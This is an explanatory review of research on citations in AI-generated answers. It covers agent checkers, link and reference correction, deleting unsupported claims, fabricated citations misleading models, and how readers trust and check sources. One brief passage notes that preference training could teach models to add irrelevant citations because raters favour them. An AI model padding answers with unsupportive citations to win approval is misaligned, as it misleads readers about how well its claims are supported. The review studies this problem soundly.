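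Checks may work better when the sources are a small, complete set of records. In *KAPPA* (2026), a group of AI agents checks the proofs in statistics papers, and a separate agent compares the final report with the group's records. The separate agent found errors in every report. Five reports had between 14 and 25 errors each, including one or two major ones. One draft recommended adding an argument to a paper that none of the agents' reviews had suggested, and the system replaced the sentence with what the reviews had concluded. These counts don't include any errors that the checking agent missed.

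Researchers can plant errors to find out what a checker misses. The citation checker in *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system for writing research papers, caught every planted miscitation in three runs and flagged no unaltered citations. In one case, a sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper on a different technique, loss correction. The checker described what the paper does, and in most cases it also named the paper the sentence should have cited. But the experiment covered only citations that researchers had switched to the wrong paper, so it doesn't show how well the checker handles subtler mistakes.

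Revision can also remove citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) asked deep research agents to improve their own reports. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reflected on its reports and rewrote them, 68% had no citations. Even when the request was only about format, 21% of its revised reports had none. On average, OpenAI's agent lost about 7 supported claims and 11 citations in revision. A revision step therefore needs a check that citations have been kept.

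### Correcting links and references

A program can check whether a link works without judging what the page says. Rao and colleagues gave three models with web search a tool that reports whether a web address works and, if it doesn't, whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The models answered 435 expert questions and could test and replace their links before finishing. The table shows the share of links confirmed as not working and the average number of correction rounds.

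| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, used the tool but often kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links did not work.

The confirmed share misses some dead links, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed. Many of these links lead to sites that block automated visitors or require payment. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for all three models, around 1% to 2% of all proposed links were dead but unconfirmed, more than the confirmed share for each model. The improvement is still large for GPT-5.1, but smaller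 for Claude than it appears in the table.

The experiment measured only whether the cited pages exist. A model can pass by replacing a dead link with any working page, even one that does not support the claim. Rao and colleagues did not measure how well the pages supported the claims before and after the corrections, so we can't tell how often this happened.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar correction for scholarly references. A model with web search wrote a reference, then received the paper's official record and revised the reference. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revisions introduced errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and used the records in a single stage. Separating the steps may have helped because a model that has finished searching has fewer similar papers to confuse.

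The figures probably overstate the benefit, because clibib, the program that supplied the official records, was also the main source of the answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch checked many of the answers against other databases, but a model that copied a wrong page number from clibib could still be marked correct. As with the link checker, the test did not measure whether the cited sources supported the claims.

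### Deleting unsupported claims

Deletion needs no new evidence, so it is cheaper than correction. Deleting the five unsupported claims from the earlier ten-claim answer has the following effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 7 | 4 |
| False claims | 3 | 1 |
| Factual error rate | 30% | 20% |
| Unsupported rate | 50% | 0% |

The attribution check removes two false claims and three true ones from the answer. One of the five remaining claims is false, but it passes the check because its source contains the same error.

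After deletion, the factual error rate is the error rate among the supported claims. Deletion therefore lowers the rate only if unsupported claims are false more often than supported ones. In this example, 40% of the unsupported claims and 20% of the supported ones are false. This pattern is probably typical, but it could reverse if the sources are unreliable or if most of the unsupported claims are facts that nobody bothers to write down.

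These figures are also for a perfect checker. If the checker instead caught 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones, with both rates the same for true and false claims, an average of 4.2 true claims and 1.3 false ones would remain. The error rate would be about 24%.

Looking for better sources would preserve more of the answer. In the best case, new searches would find support for the three true claims and the system would delete only the two false ones. Seven true claims and one false claim would remain, an error rate of 12.5%. This would take at least five more searches, and a search for pages that support a false claim may well find some.

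A system can also keep an unsupported claim and label it unverified. Whether this is better than deleting the claim depends on how people will use the answer. A lawyer preparing a court filing would probably rather lose three true statements than include one that rests on an invented case. Someone exploring an unfamiliar subject might prefer to keep all five and check the ones that matter.

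## Can citations mislead models and readers?

A citation can make a false claim look better supported, even if the source does not exist. Researchers have tested whether this misleads language models and human readers.

### False claims with invented citations

Mao and colleagues tested models with FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims about history, popular culture, science and other subjects. Each claim comes in three versions. The first is the claim alone, such as "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998" (they formed in 1993). The other two add an invented attribution, either to a random organisation or publication or to one that suits the topic, as in "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998."

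The table shows the percentage of responses labelled as hallucinations.

| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.97% | 63.62% | 61.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.56% | 53.28% | 45.82% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.45% | 77.91% | 70.83% |

In this test, a response counted as a hallucination if GPT-4.1, without web access, judged it to be one. In many cases the tested model had accepted the false claim or added to it. When the prompt included the claim that a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader, GPT-4o-mini replied that George Lucas is American. When the prompt credited the same claim to analysts at the Associated Press, GPT-4o-mini called Lucas Canadian and praised the analysts' "research".

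The size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4.1, which labeled the responses, was right only 75.2% of the time on a standard hallucination benchmark. It also marked some responses as hallucinated because they repeated an implausible source, which could explain why random citations scored worse than matched ones. The prompts that Mao and colleagues print are also statements with no question, so a model might expand on them rather than check them.

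All three models date from 2024 or earlier. FalseCite also contains only false claims and invented citations, so it can't show how citations affect true claims or whether real citations have the same effect.

### True claims with invented citations

The June 2026 benchmark *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It also tests the claims without citations. A model that searches the literature can encounter a true claim with a fabricated citation, because some published papers now contain fabricated references.

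They tested seven models, including small models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none of those companies' largest. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judged the responses and was told whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of responses it labelled as hallucinations.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
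| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

A fabricated citation raised the error rate on true claims in every model, by about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek and more than 22 for Llama. Khurana and colleagues say that all seven models made the most errors on true claims with fabricated citations. But in their own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

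Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini. But "real" means only that the publication exists. Half of the citations come from a different field than the claim, and the real citations for general-knowledge claims are taken from the other three fields. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how models respond to a source that supports the claim. The prompts also give details such as the author, journal and year, but not the source's text, which a RAG system would supply. Khurana and colleagues warn that citations reduce accuracy in RAG systems, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

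Fabricated citations lowered some models' error rates on false claims. Llama's rate fell by 13.9 points and Claude's by 6.5, and GPT-5.4 mini's also fell. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the citation leads these models to examine the claim more closely. Closer examination should also have reduced errors on true claims, but these three models had the largest increases in those errors. A simpler explanation is that a citation makes them more likely to reject any claim it accompanies. Fabricated citations raised errors on false claims in the two Gemma models and Phi-4, by up to 4.6 points, and barely changed DeepSeek's rate.

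Models may reject a claim partly because it poorly matches the cited source. DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations, but on 35.7% of legal claims with citations from other fields. The journal's prestige had almost no effect on any model.

The judge's labels leave some doubt about this explanation. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as denials of correct facts, but the judge also saw details of the source and gave each response a single yes-or-no verdict. Some responses labeled as hallucinations may have accepted the true claim and repeated the invented source. Separate labels for the claim and the source would show how often each error occurred.

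### Do citations increase readers' trust?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. Some of those who saw citations got links to web pages that a search had found for the answer, and the rest got links taken at random from other people's questions.

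Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their evidence is weak. In their statistical model, a relevant citation added 0.39 points and a random one added 0.27 less, or about 0.13. The estimates of 0.39 and 0.27 each have a standard error of about 0.09, so an increase of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

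Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence from a much larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed Google's AI answers to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults, using nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Adding references increased people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and the effect of valid references did not differ significantly from that of invented or broken ones. When Li and Aral analysed the questions separately, the increase was significant for only three of the nine, so the effect may depend on the subject.

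Random links did worse than relevant ones in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but invented references did as well as valid ones in Li and Aral's. This could be because an invented reference can look relevant, while a random link may be about something else.

Studies in which people choose between competing answers give mixed evidence on whether citations mislead readers. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compares AI systems that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a model of users' choices. In *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers based on scientific literature, users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer but more varied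 citations and marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

Developers often train models on human preferences. If raters prefer answers with irrelevant citations, training could teach models to add more of them.

### Do readers open the sources?

Readers rarely check citations. Ding and colleagues' participants did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Even that figure is generous, because the study counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as checking it.

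Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. Seeing the address may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose what to check. Those who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

People seldom open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed answers from nine chatbots. They used ChatGPT's references most, but moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most average satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to rank the chatbots.

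People click on cited sources even less often in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

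The 1% may be slightly too low because Chapekis and colleagues retrieved the search pages in April, when some overviews may have had different sources, and recorded at most three sources for each. Many searches also don't call for verification. Still, the true figure would have to be far higher to show that readers routinely check the sources.

Citations can still encourage some checking. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw answers with references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw the same answers without references.

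### Do citations help readers catch errors?

Readers who open a source can find out that the answer is wrong, and trust ratings do not measure this. The most direct evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer that was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

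The table shows how often people's own final answers were correct.

| What came with the AI answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong, adding sources raised people's accuracy by 10 points if the AI gave no explanation and by about 6 points if it gave one. Sources also helped when the AI was right, so they did not simply make people more suspicious. An explanation alone made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

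The gain came even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they did not. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. The table is better evidence of a benefit because the researchers controlled which answers had sources.

When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two-thirds of those answers were still wrong.

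The sources in this experiment were all real, relevant and generally accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might not help and could make a wrong answer more convincing. Since citations from current systems often fail to support the claims they are attached to, the benefit could be smaller in everyday use.

The form in which readers see a source also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a second AI. The analysis excluded people who rarely opened this material, so the results describe readers who do consult it.

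| Material | Seconds per answer | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but this hides a large difference in how many wrong answers they caught. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers that a group rejected. The last two columns both count correct answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

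judged correctly − accepted = 0.3*r* − 0.3(1 − *r*)

For the AI explanations, 0.808 − 0.865 = 0.3(2*r* − 1), so *r*, the share of errors readers caught, is about 41%. The same calculation gives about 74% for the full article and 81% for the three paragraphs, so readers caught almost twice as many errors with text from the source as with AI explanations. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full article, though its lead over the three paragraphs was not statistically significant.

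Irons and colleagues did not include a group without supporting material, so their experiment can't show how many errors people would have caught without it.

### When a reader misjudges the support

Reading a source helps only if the reader can tell whether it supports the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians who answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

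Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no group without citations, so the gain may have come partly from the AI's answer itself or from a second look at the question.

The table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

| Case | Physician judged at least one passage supportive | Physician judged no passage supportive |
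|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when they found no support for the AI's wrong answer, but usually gave it up when they thought a passage supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like evidence even when it does not establish the answer.

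The comparison includes only 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong and the physician had been right. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. Chanda and colleagues propose separating these explanations by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic, and by including answers with no citations.
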